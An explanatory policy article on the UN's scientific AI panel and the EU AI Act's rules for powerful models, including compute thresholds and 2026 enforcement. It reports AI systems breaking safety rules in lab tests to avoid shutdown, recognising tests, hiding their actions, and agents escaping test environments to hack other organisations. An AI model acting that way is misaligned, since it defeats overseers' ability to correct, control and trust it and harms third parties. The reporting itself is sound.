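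The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report came out on 1 July. It mainly warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some systems broke safety rules in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for solid proof may get it too late to act. The executive summary includes the phrase "catastrophic outcomes" but does not mention extinction.

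Much of the report covers other topics, including earlier detection of breast cancer, sexual deepfakes and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. It acknowledges where evidence is weak. For example, it cites both a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data showing almost no effect. It also says there is little evidence on whether existing AI rules work, which makes it harder for governments to decide which rules to adopt.

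The panel's first short brief, published on 21 September, examined an incident that summer in which AI agents, during an evaluation at OpenAI, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief appeared within months of the incident, far faster than anything the IPCC produces, partly because the panel's findings don't need UN approval.

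Critics think the panel is too lenient with companies. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and that the panel itself is opaque. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had earlier made a related complaint about the July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. The charge of leniency is somewhat overstated, because the brief faults basic security and the report criticises the companies' control over safety testing. The complaint about opacity is harder to answer, and Britain had already urged the members in February to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement.

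### The Global Dialogue

The panel presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of up to two days that the same resolution created. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Representatives of more than 170 countries attended, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The next is due in New York in May 2027.

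This meeting is the most likely place for a coordinated response to the panel's work, if there is one, but it can't make binding rules. Isabella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House called the two UN bodies the most inclusive approach to governing AI so far but predicted that they would be "mostly powerless", as Min reported in *UN leaders are concerned about AI’s potential harms*. The IPCC can't make rules either, yet its first report helped lead to the 1992 climate treaty. But governments wanted that treaty, whereas the United States, which has the most AI computing power, opposes the UN's role in AI. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's and the Dialogue's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that starts in September 2027.

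### How close did they come to her plan?

| | Von der Leyen's proposal | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Scientists, technology companies, independent experts | Over 100 experts, with an advisory panel of government and international nominees | 40 experts, appointed by the General Assembly |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
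| Companies | At the table | Industry can contribute | No seats, though some members have company ties |
| Governments approve the text | Not stated | No | No |
| Output | Not stated, but meant to allow a fast response | Roughly yearly, with updates | Yearly, with short briefs |

The UN panel is the closer match because it is global and covers benefits as well as risks. But this resemblance is poor evidence that von der Leyen's proposal influenced it, since many people were proposing an IPCC for AI in 2023. The Secretary-General announced his advisory group that July, two months before her speech. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the panel came directly from a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisers. The EU did not mention her proposal in its statements to the panel and the Dialogue in September 2025, June 2026 and July 2026.

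Her speech may have made European diplomats keener on the idea, but Europe's practical contributions are easier to trace. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution. Spain also hosted the panel's first in-person meeting, in Madrid, and Spain and Germany helped pay for the panel's work.

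## What did the December 2023 deal on the AI Act settle?

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU reached political agreement on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023. They agreed to impose legal duties in Europe on makers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Makers of the most powerful models would also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The final law lists loss of control over AI among those risks, though only in an explanatory passage, and does not list extinction. The EU has since postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI but kept the rules for powerful models on schedule. The Commission may soon open its first formal investigations under them.

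### Who did what

In July 2019, before she took office, von der Leyen promised in her political guidelines to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. The Commission published a policy paper in February 2020 but did not propose the law until April 2021, more than a year after her deadline. Even so, her promise is probably a large part of why the EU had a head start when ChatGPT came out.

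Other people then decided what the law would contain. The national ministers settled their position in December 2022 and Parliament settled its own in June 2023 (Radel-Cormann, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*, 2024). The two sides then negotiated in a trilogue, where the Commission mediates and suggests wording but has no vote. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for Parliament. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led for the Council because Spain held its rotating presidency. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, spoke for the Commission. He said the last round lasted 37 hours (*Statement by Commissioner Breton*, 2023).

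### How general-purpose models got into the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for risky ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It left most other uses alone. General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme, because the company that trains one cannot know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to rank job applicants.

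Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. It wanted makers of foundation models of any size to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It also wanted makers of generative models to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

In November 2023, when the trilogue was already well advanced, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the model itself. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. The whole proposal for the Act had rested on the same argument about uses, so it was not just a cover for these interests. But under this approach, a small firm that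 built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would have to answer for faults it could neither see nor repair.

The Commission then circulated a compromise with two tiers of duties, and the negotiators settled the matter in the first 22 hours of the final round. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the three governments. Parliament did win the main dispute, because the duties are binding and carry fines, but the governments also won concessions. Parliament had wanted every foundation model's maker to manage risks, whereas the deal requires this only of the largest models' makers. The deal also kept codes as a way for companies to show how they comply. President Emmanuel Macron still complained within days that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

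The Council did better in the second half of the talks, on policing and security. Parliament had wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. According to Agence Europe, the Council won exceptions for preventing terrorist attacks and for finding victims or suspects of listed serious crimes. It also kept military uses of AI outside the law. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act member states give green light to political agreement*, Italy and Austria still had reservations when the member states' ambassadors approved the text in early 2024, and Austria's concerned data protection. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

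### What von der Leyen said about the deal

In her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement* (2023), von der Leyen called the deal "a historic moment" and the Act the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. She recalled the commitment in her political guidelines and added, "and we delivered". That is fair, except that she had promised to propose the legislation within her first 100 days in office and missed that deadline. She also said the Act would contribute to global guardrails.

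Von der Leyen used much of her statement to promote AI. She mentioned access to European supercomputers for start-ups, more than €1 billion a year for research and innovation, and about 100 companies interested in applying the main rules early. She said the agreement "focuses regulation on identifiable risks".

That phrase describes the older part of the law well, since a biased recruitment tool is an identifiable risk, but it poorly describes the newer part, which requires developers to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. Von der Leyen did not mention the rules for powerful models, although they were the part of the deal closest to the extinction warning she had quoted three months earlier. *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, a European Commission press release that includes a shorter version of her remarks, does have a section on those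 rules.

### The two tiers

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out the basic duties for general-purpose models in Article 53. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must have a policy for complying with copyright law, including authors' refusals to have their work used for training, and must publish a summary of its training material. Unless the model is open source, the developer must also keep technical documentation for the regulator and give companies that build on the model the information they need.

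Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose in the EU
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

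Open-source developers have no exemption from these.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. This figure is a total for the whole of training, so even a slow computer could reach it by running for long enough. Agence Europe mistakenly described it as a measure of computing speed.

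A rule of thumb gives the approximate total for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is below the threshold, so its developer has only the basic duties. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Meta released two models of roughly these sizes in 2024. The smaller one would have crossed the threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

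### Is computing power a good test?

The main objection to the threshold is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, for example by training a small model on the answers of a large one. A model can also do better on hard problems by spending longer on each one, which adds nothing to its training total. A dangerous model could therefore stay below 10^25. And as training gets cheaper, the threshold covers more models that are well behind the best and pose no unusual risk.

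Defenders of the threshold reply that it is only a first filter. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The number is also much harder to dispute than a judgement of how dangerous a model is. The Commission can put a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier because of its abilities or reach, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not belong there. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

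The reply is convincing as a defence of the law's design. In practice, it depends on the Commission having enough skilled staff to notice a dangerous model below the line. The legislators evidently saw this, because they added a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. (It is a separate body from the UN's panel.)

### How far the law reaches the danger she had quoted

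The Act's articles define systemic risk broadly, to include serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but they do not mention loss of control. Recital 110, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, gives more detail. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles.

The recital gives examples of risks developers should watch for. Many of them, such as weapons, hacking and self-copying models, also appear in the G7 code of conduct, so the Hiroshima process did influence binding EU law. The recital also names "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning a model that does not do what people want and that they cannot correct.

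The largest disaster that *Recital 110* describes is a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Neither the recital nor the articles on general-purpose models mention human extinction. The difference in scale may matter less than it seems to, because a developer that prevents its models from escaping human control has dealt with both risks.

The law's methods are a more serious limit. A developer needs no permission to train or release a model, and the Act sets no maximum level of risk. The company assesses its own model first. The Commission can then demand documents, run its own tests, and require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. These powers are strong for products on sale, but they would come late if a model caused a catastrophe before it went on sale.

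A code of practice filled in some of the detail in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of upper-tier models. Under that chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Legislators had left this danger in a recital of the Act, and the code made it a standard item in companies' safety work.

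OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code that summer. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the code are binding, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The code also gives its signatories less legal protection than an official technical standard would. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only official standards create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

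### The delays of 2026

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly postpones the rules on high-risk uses, by 16 months for uses such as recruitment and by a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

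| Rules | Start date in the 2024 law | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | Not in the law | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
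| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators justified the delay by saying that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, which was true. European Parliament Research records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first finished standard came out only in October 2026. But the delay also exempts more systems, because those already on the market when the rules start don't have to comply until their makers significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

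Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and merely buy Brussels time. She has a point, since most of the postponed requirements will eventually apply much as legislators wrote them in 2024. But the delay still matters to someone whom a biased recruitment tool turns down in 2027, before those requirements apply.

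The amendments did not change Articles 51, 53 and 55, so the 10^25 threshold and the duties for powerful models are the same as in 2024. The AI Office also gained powers over systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates. The 2026 timetable gives some support to the 2023 complaint that the extinction warning drew attention away from present harms, because the protections against discrimination are the ones delayed.

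### The first test

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first important case may concern the incidents that summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

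According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Some headlines in October had already described an EU investigation, but the Commission had not announced a formal one by early December.

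The Act exempts research, as well as testing before a model goes on sale. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the law's reach. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

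There are reasonable arguments on both sides. Legislators wrote the exemption so that researchers could experiment without a regulator's approval, and a test inside a company seems to fit that purpose. But *Recital 110* recognises that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model", which suggests that legislators thought danger could begin before release. The Commission's case would be stronger if the agents ran on a model that the company was already selling in Europe, because the company would then already have a duty to assess and reduce that model's risks.

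The narrow reading would oddly require a company to guard against its model escaping from a customer's computer but not from the company's own laboratory, where developers first try out their most capable systems. If the Commission adopts the wider reading and imposes a fine, either company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.
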